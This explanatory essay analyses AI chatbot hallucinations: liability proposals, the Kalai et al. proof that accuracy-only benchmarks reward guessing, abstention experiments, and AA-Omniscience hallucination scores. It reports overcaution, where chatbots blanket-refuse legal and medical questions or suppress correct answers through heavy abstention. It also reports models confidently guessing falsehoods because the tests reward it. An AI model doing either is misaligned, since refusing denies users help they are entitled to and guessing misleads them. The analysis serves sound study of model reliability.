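Schneier and Sanders mainly want companies to pay for their AI systems' errors. They argue that a company should be liable for an AI system's summary if it would be liable for the same summary by a human writer. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace writers and doctors with software that is cheaper and frees them from blame. They hope that liability will push Google to improve its system until errors like the one about MacIsaac are "exceedingly rare". Volokh fears that some products will not survive this liability, but Schneier and Sanders write, "We're OK with this outcome." They do not estimate what users would lose if accurate answers disappeared along with the false ones.

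Their comparison with human writers also supports a less strict standard than it seems to. Like the comparison with doctors, it leads to fault-based liability, because the Georgia law that Monroe cites requires a person suing for libel to show at least negligence. A court would have to decide what proper care means for a sentence that no employee wrote or read. Strict liability would avoid that question, but the comparison with human writers doesn't justify it. Bhardwaj's test of foreseeable harm has a similar problem, because a company can foresee that some answers will be false but not which ones.

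The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports a poll of American voters in which 79 percent said companies should definitely or probably be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. The question covers any harmful advice, though, including advice that is factually correct.

MacCarthy uses the human standard too, but he comes closest to demanding zero errors when the subject is law, medicine or mental health. He argues that companies must either make sure their chatbots' answers on these subjects are not dangerous or have the chatbots decline to answer. A company could meet this demand today by having its chatbot refuse all such questions. That would mostly hurt people who can't afford a lawyer or a doctor, some of whom would have received a correct answer.

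## Whether models can be trained not to state falsehoods

The third position is that a model should decline only the questions it would probably get wrong. Companies then don't need to build a model that knows everything, and users don't have to find the errors themselves with only a warning. This works only if companies can train a model to decline the right questions.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that models can be trained not to state falsehoods. It appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after OpenAI had released an earlier version in September 2025. The paper gives two causes of hallucination. The first stage of training leads a model to make false statements even if its training text contains none. Later stages should remove them, but companies compare their models on tests that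 reward guessing. Three of the four researchers work or used to work at OpenAI.

### Writing a statement and judging one

The first part of the argument connects writing statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under conditions that the first stage of training tends to produce, a model that would be bad at judging statements must also write false ones.

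"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with a finite set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest false, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. This assumption favours the model, since real training text contains mistakes. The paper then sets the task of sorting valid statements from false ones, where half come from the same source as the training text and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement is accepted as valid if its probability is greater than one divided by the number of false statements in the original set.

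The judge can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. Suppose, though, that the model gives the rejected statements as a group about the right total probability. Then whatever is missing from the valid ones must have gone to false ones. The result is a lower bound on errors:

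*G* ≥ 2*J* − *v* − *δ*

Here *G* is the share of the model's output that is false, *J* is the judge's error rate on the sorting task, and *v* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. The last term, *δ*, is a loose measure of calibration that compares the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements with their total probability in the source of the training text.

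Birthdays show how the bound works. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and the training text always gives a date whenever it mentions a birthday. There are 365 possible dates, of which 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the sorting task, so *J* is 1/2. Since the judge accepts nothing, *δ* is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, and a model that picks dates evenly is wrong 364 times out of 365.

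The bound is weak unless *δ* is small. In the first stage of training, a model's score improves when it gives more probability to the text it sees. If it gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the score, so training tends to reduce *δ*. This reasoning applies only to the "base model" produced by the first stage. Later training optimizes for other goals and can increase *δ* again.

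### Facts that appear only once

A company can't list all the facts that its training text leaves out, but it can estimate how many there are. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a large pile of obituaries appear exactly once, the chance that the next obituary contains a birthday not yet in the pile is also about 20 percent.

They conclude from this that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20 percent of all birthday facts wrong. The errors come from birthdays the model never saw, and the share that appears once indicates how many of those to expect. The model could still memorise every birthday that appears once.

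The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that a model's output can't depend on an answer it never saw. The missing birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the judge accepts, it will on average get half of the sorting task wrong for the people whose birthdays are missing.

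The full bound has several corrections. If *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, *E* the number of wrong answers to each question and *N* the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99 percent

*G* ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

If *s* is 20 percent, there are 364 wrong dates and *δ* is zero, the bound is 18.9 percent for a billion training examples but only 7.7 percent for a million. The figure of 20 percent is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. The bound can't be raised much above *s*, because a program that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest makes errors at roughly the rate *s*.

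This result applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and can't be worked out from one another. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because every capital appears many times in training data. By the same reasoning, models should rarely invent book and article references, since published work tends to be mentioned repeatedly, but invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

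Models also make errors when they have all the information they need. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. A company can fix errors like these by building a better model, but a model asked for a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text has to look it up or decline to answer.

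### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after later training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore gives a model a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure it is. For example, a model that picks a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, but no chance if it declines to answer.

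The researchers checked ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply that contains factual errors may get 5 or 6.

In 2025 OpenAI used two of its own models to illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues later reran the test, both in the usual way and with an instruction to always make a best guess.

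| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, usual question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, usual question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

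In OpenAI's comparison of two models that are now old, o4-mini gave two more correct answers per hundred questions than GPT-5-mini and 49 more wrong ones, yet it would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The last two rows show that when GPT-5-mini had to guess, it was wrong about as often as o4-mini. It had made fewer errors because it declined more questions, not because it knew much more.

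This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods. It is weaker evidence that the tests are why hallucinations persist, because nobody has yet shown that companies would release more cautious models if the tests changed. OpenAI chooses which results to publish, and it has published scores on several of the tests its researchers criticise. A company may also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that always answers.

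### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. Some school exams already do this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect to score

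*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. This is greater than zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than *t* sure.

Whether a model that is 70 percent sure should answer or abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the expected score for answering is +0.7, so the model should answer. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the model should still answer because the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4. The model should abstain at *t* = 0.75, where the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is −0.2, and at *t* = 0.9, where the penalty is 9 points and the expected score is −2.0.

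Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea, but writing the rule into the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an "open rubric", is newer. If the penalty is secret, no single model can do best under every penalty. People will also argue about which penalty is fair, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. If the rule is in the question, one model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large.

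Outside a test, though, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. In practice, the provider would have to choose *t* for them and recognise how serious an error would be for each question.

### What the inevitability theorems assume

Several papers have argued that no amount of training can eliminate hallucinations. OpenAI's researchers reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else. This program would be useless for most of what people ask chatbots, but it would never hallucinate, so any proof that hallucinations are inevitable must depend on some further assumption.

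In the bound by Kalai and colleagues, that assumption is that *δ* is small. Consider a model that answers "I don't know" whenever someone asks for a birthday it never saw, although its training text always gave a date. The model puts all its probability on a reply that had zero probability in the training text, so *δ* is 1. The bound then falls below zero, and the theorem no longer implies any errors. *δ* is high only because the model has stopped imitating the confident way people write about birthdays, not because it has lost information about its own uncertainty.

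Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument, which applies to every language model that a computer can run. They represent the truth as a function that gives one correct output for every input, and count any other output as a hallucination. They then list the models and construct a truth function that disagrees with each model on at least one input, for instance with the first model on the first input and the second model on the second. A more elaborate version makes every model on the list hallucinate on infinitely many inputs.

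The theorem relies on an unlimited supply of questions and on choosing the correct answers after seeing the models, so it doesn't identify any ordinary question, such as one about a date or a drug dose, that a model must get wrong. More importantly, the paper's definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. Xu and colleagues prove that no model can answer everything correctly, but a model can still avoid presenting falsehoods as fact by abstaining.

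*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats this argument and adds problems that no computer program can solve in general. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Every model must fail on infinitely many cases. But a model could run the program for a minute, say "it stops" if it does, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. That model would leave infinitely many cases unanswered without ever making a false statement. The paper also argues that a model of finite size can't store everything and that learning rare facts takes an impractical amount of text. These limits restrict how many questions a model can answer correctly, but it can still avoid false statements by saying that it doesn't know.

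Other results bear more closely on the practical difficulty. OpenAI's researchers summarise them as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model that abstains still fails in the second way. Yona and colleagues estimated the size of a similar loss in a simulation.

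The theorems therefore leave companies to choose how many correct answers to give up for each falsehood they prevent. That number can be lower if a model is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and only experiments can show how well a model does this.

### What happens when models are told the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing wrong answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent of all questions, and its correct answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent, and its correct answers from 71 to 61 percent.

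Many users would probably accept that exchange, but all four models lost accuracy, so a company that cared only about accuracy, the usual score, would reject the method. When the questions stated the penalty, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, it worked differently, by choosing the better of the two answers.) It also takes more computation, since the model has to answer twice and then compare the answers.

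Without this extra check, the models also abstained more in nearly every case as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models seem to respond to the wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the number in it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four openly available models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At *t* = 0.75, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. But with that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

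A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. Without the extra line, the models did this on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and one did so on 40 percent. Moon also tested whether the models failed because they didn't know how sure to be. The prompt gave the probability that the model's own answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with *t*. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

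With the extra line, these models answered less than a tenth of the questions and got over 80 percent of those right. When they had to answer every question, they got between 35 and 61 percent right, so the line had also suppressed most of their correct answers. Someone who looked only at how often they abstained could therefore mistake them for very careful models. The larger models in the *Nature* experiment did better, and Moon's results may not apply to them.

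Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got better results by combining three instructions in one prompt. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the points for each outcome, and gave it a short list of principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only above 70 percent confidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to check whether it had been right to abstain.

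On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things, GPT-5 mini normally gave about 45 correct and 52 wrong answers per hundred questions. With the full prompt, it gave about 36 correct and 20 wrong. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the wrong answers to 6 but left only 23 correct ones. Cautious instructions can prevent many false statements, and careful wording preserves more of the true ones. For GPT-5 mini, however, hiding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than the full prompt.

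Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have made the model decline unless it was more than 99 percent sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at 42 to 43 percent. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points made the model more cautious, and that share fell to 29 percent. It still answered some questions, although it would have scored higher by always abstaining, since a correct answer earned only 1 point.

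### Training a model to abstain, or training something to check it

If instructions have only a rough effect, the next step is to build the penalty into training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues did this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) with Qwen3-14B, an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning and scored several of the model's replies to each question. They compared four versions of the procedure, running each three times.

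Before training, the model answered 79 percent of questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA when the prompt stated a threshold, and 43 percent of those answers were wrong. After training, it answered between 28 and 46 percent, depending on the version, and 22 to 31 percent of those answers were wrong. Training clearly made the model more cautious, but the differences between versions varied from run to run. No version scored better on average than a method that needs much less computation, which asks the original model how likely each answer is to be true and hides the doubtful answers.

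This kind of training compares a model's replies with each other. If none of its replies to a question is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change and the model learns nothing from the higher threshold. The model has to abstain some of the time before training can teach it when to abstain.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, on 8,000 question-answer pairs marked right or wrong, to decide which answers to show. The selector works much like the judge in the proof by Kalai and colleagues. Compared with the simpler method, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and reduced the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Caution alone can't explain the lower error rate, because the selector also showed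 more answers.

The selector also beat the simpler method on NQ-Open, a set based on real Google searches, but not by enough to be useful. It reduced the share of shown answers that were wrong from 64 to 43 percent, but declining every question would still have scored better. Some answers marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected form, yet the selector's score remained slightly negative after the researchers corrected the marking on a sample of them. Moon found a similar problem with a threshold set on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA. A provider can't know in advance what its users will ask, so a check that works well only on familiar kinds of questions leaves users exposed to errors on other kinds.

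TruthRL, another reinforcement learning method, gives separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, and uses a second model to check which answers are correct. Terven and colleagues note that its data and settings also differ from theirs, so their inconclusive results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning.

The behavior a model learns from such training can be fragile. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3, to answer or decline at two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which it had not seen in training, the model answered only 1 percent of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered over 90 percent. A version trained on four thresholds adjusted more sensibly, answering 64 percent of questions at 0.3 and 5 percent at 0.75. The same added sentence still made it answer almost everything, so a user who only wanted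 a short reply would unknowingly turn off its caution.

A model's internal activity suggests one reason why abstention is hard to bring about from outside. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models on questions that have no answer or whose supporting text is missing. For each question, they measured whether the model was more likely to begin an answer or a reply such as "I don't know". They then looked for the parts of the network that influence this choice and found that it depends mainly on a small share of them, typically about 5 percent.

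The parts of a model that push towards answering tend to act early, and those that push towards abstaining act late. The models did detect something wrong with the unanswerable questions, since on average they leaned less towards answering them. But on 27 percent of those questions the late signal didn't outweigh the early one. In such cases the model already has the information it needs to abstain, so teaching it more about the world would not fix the problem.

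Strengthening the late signal doesn't solve it either. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified those parts moderately, the models answered 20 percent of the unanswerable questions instead of 30, but wrongly declined 42 percent of the answerable ones, up from 32. A small separate program that read the activity of both groups of parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81 percent of the time, 12 points more often than the models did on their own, and wrongly declined only 13 percent of answerable questions. It also improved the choices on two sets of questions it had not been trained on, by about 7 points on average.

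These questions are easier to decline than the ones that cause most trouble in ordinary use, because they have no correct answer that the model could have given instead. The experiment didn't cover questions that have an answer the model gets wrong, such as a real person's birthday. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so only the company that makes a closed product such as ChatGPT could use it on that product.

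## How often current products state falsehoods

Current commercial models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their makers, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. In the fall of 2026, leading models' hallucination rates on this test ranged from 4 to 59 percent. The rate measures guessing rather than the share of answers that are false, so a model with a higher rate can state fewer falsehoods than one with a lower rate.

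### What the test asks

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how the firm built the first version. An AI agent uses authoritative academic and industry sources to write questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The agent rewrites or discards any question that has more than one right answer. For instance, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. The firm also tests the questions on models from many companies to keep them hard enough that only an expert would know the answers.

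The model has to answer without documents or a search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the reply. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

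The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis took out the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on v1.1 because of these changes, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### From the published scores to the number of false answers

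Suppose that out of every hundred questions a model gets *c* right and *i* wrong. On the rest it declines or gives a partially correct answer. Artificial Analysis reports three numbers:

- accuracy = *c*
- net score = *c* − *i*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (100 − *c*)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model said something false when it didn't give the correct answer, so it leaves out the questions that the model got right.

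The highest scorer is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest before it answers, it has an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between the two is the share of questions it got wrong, which is 12 percent. It did not get 21 percent right, and 12 is about 57 percent of 21. (The published scores are whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 percent.)

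Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has a rate of 4 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Argon's accuracy at 48 percent and its net score at 46, so it was wrong on 2 percent of the questions and declined or gave a partial answer on the other 50 percent. It gave 31 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.2 and 10 fewer false ones.

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
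|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones by the same arithmetic, as do the "Wrong" and "Neither" columns.

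OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, has a hallucination rate of 59 percent at maximum effort, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks its accuracy second only to that of Fable 5.2, which puts it between the 65 percent of Opus 5.5 and the 79 percent of Fable 5.2. Astra was therefore wrong on between 12 and 21 percent of all questions. The headline "Astra hallucinates 59 percent of the time" would overstate its error rate by a factor of about three or more if it referred to all questions.

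*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes this mistake, defining the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. In the same passage, it reports a model with an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Under that definition, the two figures could not add up to more than 100 percent, but they total 142. Read correctly, they mean that the model was wrong on about 40 percent of the questions.

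The rate is also a poor way to rank models that differ in how many questions they can answer correctly. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5, but it stated fewer falsehoods, 12 per hundred questions compared with 17, because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to get wrong. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 had correctly answered one of the nine questions per hundred that it left open, its rate would have risen from 57 percent to 60 percent (12 out of 20) with no new false statements.

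This means a correct answer can lower a model's score on the Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) currently weights accuracy at 10 percent of the index and a low hallucination rate at 5 percent. For Fable 5.2, that extra correct answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract about 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. Even so, the index gives models some incentive to decline to answer, unlike most of the tests that OpenAI's researchers examined. For a model like Argon, which makes few errors and leaves many questions unanswered, guessing improves the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

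### The best model depends on the cost of an error

The net score adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score by a wide margin, but one point is a mild penalty for a falsehood about something like the maximum dose of an anaesthetic.

The same answers can be rescored with heavier penalties for errors. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, which suits a user who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure, the three models score almost the same, with about 43 for Fable 5.2, 45 for Carbon and 42 for Argon. If the penalty is 9 points, for a user who wants 90 percent, Argon leads with about 30 and Carbon has about 19. Fable 5.2 falls to about −29, so this user would be better off with a model that never answered.

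The comparison slightly disadvantages Fable 5.2, because its prompts did not mention the heavier penalties. It might have declined more questions if they had, as the older models in the *Nature* experiment mostly did.

### How far the scores apply to ordinary use

None of these figures measures how often a chatbot is wrong in an ordinary conversation. Jackson and colleagues caution that their groupings of models may not hold for questions of a different difficulty. Most people ask easier questions than these, so the share of false answers in daily use could be much lower than 12 percent. But the test's prompt asks the model to decline when unsure. Most users don't think to ask for that, so they might get more guesses than the test recorded.

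The effort setting is another reason for caution, because many users of a consumer chatbot won't be getting the most expensive one. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 takes an average of 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Those averages cover the whole index, which includes long programming and research jobs, so a single factual question costs far less. Lowering the setting seems to make little difference to Fable 5.2's accuracy, at least near the top of the range. Two settings below maximum, its accuracy is 77 percent and its net score is 64, which means it gives 13 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12 at maximum.

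A single score also hides differences between subjects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test was new, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science. A company that tested its own model by subject would know where the model is weakest and could warn users about those subjects.

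### When the model can look things up

Many chatbots can search the web for information the model lacks, such as a date. Closed-book results still matter because searching for the right thing takes some knowledge of the subject. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", short for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that lacks this knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

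A product that searches only when the model is unsure also depends on the model's ability to detect its own uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit such products well. They give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which in 2025 had an accuracy of 16 percent but a hallucination rate of 26 percent, the lowest in the test.

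The late-2026 scores suggest that a product built on Argon could be more accurate than one built on Fable 5.2, even though Argon knows far less. Suppose each product runs a search whenever its model would otherwise leave a question open, and the search leads to the right answer nine times in ten and to a wrong one otherwise. Out of 100 questions, the Argon product would search on 50 and end up with 93 right and 7 wrong. The Fable 5.2 product would search on only 9 and end up with about 87 right and 13 wrong, because it would never look up the 12 questions that Fable 5.2 answered incorrectly instead of leaving open. A product that searched on every question would avoid this problem, but it would be slower and cost more to run.

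Real searches go wrong in more ways than this example allows, and Schneier and Sanders put the error rate of Google's AI Overviews at about 10 percent. That rate is close to the 13 percent of Fable 5.2's definite answers that were wrong (12 out of 91), but this doesn't show that search hardly helps, because the AA-Omniscience questions were chosen because models find them hard, while people ask Google about things like opening hours and film casts. Measuring the effect of retrieval requires giving the same model the same questions with and without it.

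Tests of professional work with documents need a stricter standard for errors, since a lawyer who files a brief with one invented fact gets no credit for the rest. Artificial Analysis applies that standard in a test it runs with Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The test has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. According to Artificial Analysis, three AI judges check each piece of work against the source documents, and the work scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. In a similar test on long medical records, an answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record.

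Small error rates add up in a document that makes many claims. If a memo makes twenty factual claims and each independently has a 4 percent chance of being false, the memo has a 44 percent chance of being free of errors. At 13 percent per claim, the chance is about 6 percent.

### How much of the error is a choice

Google's models offer the best evidence that a company can reduce a model's guessing with almost no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy was 55 percent, against 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, in the March 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore gave about 16 fewer false answers per hundred questions, and one fewer correct answer.

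The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Argon is wider still. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91 percent for Flash, which had an accuracy of 54 percent. On the same version of the test, Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 15 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Flash was therefore wrong on about 42 percent of the questions and Argon on 7 or 8 percent, although they answered about equally many correctly. Argon is a larger and newer model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Google's decisions about abstention, but it does show that a model can be about as accurate as Flash with far fewer errors.

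A single model's rate can vary with its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 percent at high effort and 4 percent at medium effort. Longer reasoning may produce more candidate answers that the model could wrongly give, or the model may answer more questions correctly at high effort while guessing at about the same number. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

Companies can also lower the rate in ways that help nobody. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate on the original test, at 1 percent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues calculated that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested in 2025, because only three had net scores above zero.

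Google's approach also reduces the number of correct answers. On the original test, Argon gave 13 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 11 or 12 fewer false ones. Their net scores were almost identical, at 42 and 43. A user who thinks a false answer is as bad as a correct one is good has little reason to prefer either model, but anyone who minds falsehoods more than that should prefer Argon.

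It is harder to tell how many of those missing answers Argon would have got right, because AA-Omniscience, unlike the experiment by Zong and colleagues, does not prompt models for a best guess after they abstain. Google is withholding a great deal of good information if Argon would have got half of them right, but little if it would have got most of them wrong.

The other way to reduce false statements is to give models more knowledge, and this accounts for much of the past year's improvement. In November 2025 the top net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, which answered 36 percent of the questions correctly and about 31 percent wrongly. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate, at 39 percent, but answered about 49 percent wrongly. By April 2026 the best accuracy was 57 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 79 percent on a version without the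 easiest questions. Its hallucination rate is about 57 percent, which is higher than the 48 percent Claude 4.1 Opus had on the older questions. Anthropic has cut false statements mostly by giving its models more knowledge, while Google has relied more on having its models decline to answer.

The limits of the technology therefore excuse some errors but not others. Fable 5.2 left only 9% of questions unanswered and got 12% wrong, and the Gemini models show that a company can greatly change the balance between unanswered questions and wrong answers if it wants to.

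### Whether rarer errors make users careless

When errors are rarer, people have less reason to check for them, as the lease example showed. AA-Omniscience doesn't involve users, so it can't measure whether people do check less, but its scores show how much the incentive to check would change.

Someone who checked every definite answer to these questions would find an error in about one in eight answers from Fable 5.2 and one in 25 from Argon. If a check takes two minutes, skipping it saves time on average as long as an error makes the user lose less than about 15 minutes with Fable 5.2, or less than about 50 with Argon.

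Less checking would cancel the benefit of fewer errors only if people were very good at checking to begin with. If Argon's users never checked anything and believed all of its false answers, they would believe about 4 false answers in every hundred definite answers. Fable 5.2's users would have to catch roughly two thirds of the false answers they receive to believe as few.

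## Whether warnings change what users do

Companies put a general warning under the chat box so that people will check important answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle AI answers that may be wrong. It concludes that general warnings have weaker and more mixed effects than the other methods researchers have tried, such as citing sources.

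Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that earlier studies often mixed up: doubting an answer (recognising that it may be wrong), checking it against another source (which may or may not reveal an error), and relying on it (letting it affect a decision). People can do any one of these without the others. The review describes a 2026 experiment in which Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers while 77 people used it for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. The people who relied on the chatbot most sometimes hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

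A warning first makes more users doubt an answer, but its effect then shrinks because not all of them check the answer or find the error. Suppose a warning raises the number of people who doubt a certain false answer from 20 in 100 to 40. If half of the doubters check and half of the checks find the error, the warning keeps five more people in 100 from believing the answer. Some doubters will also reject the answer without checking, but people who do that will reject correct answers too.

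All 18 studies looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and only two at doubt, so when a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell at which step. The conclusion about general warnings rests on only three of the 18 studies.

### Experiments on general warnings

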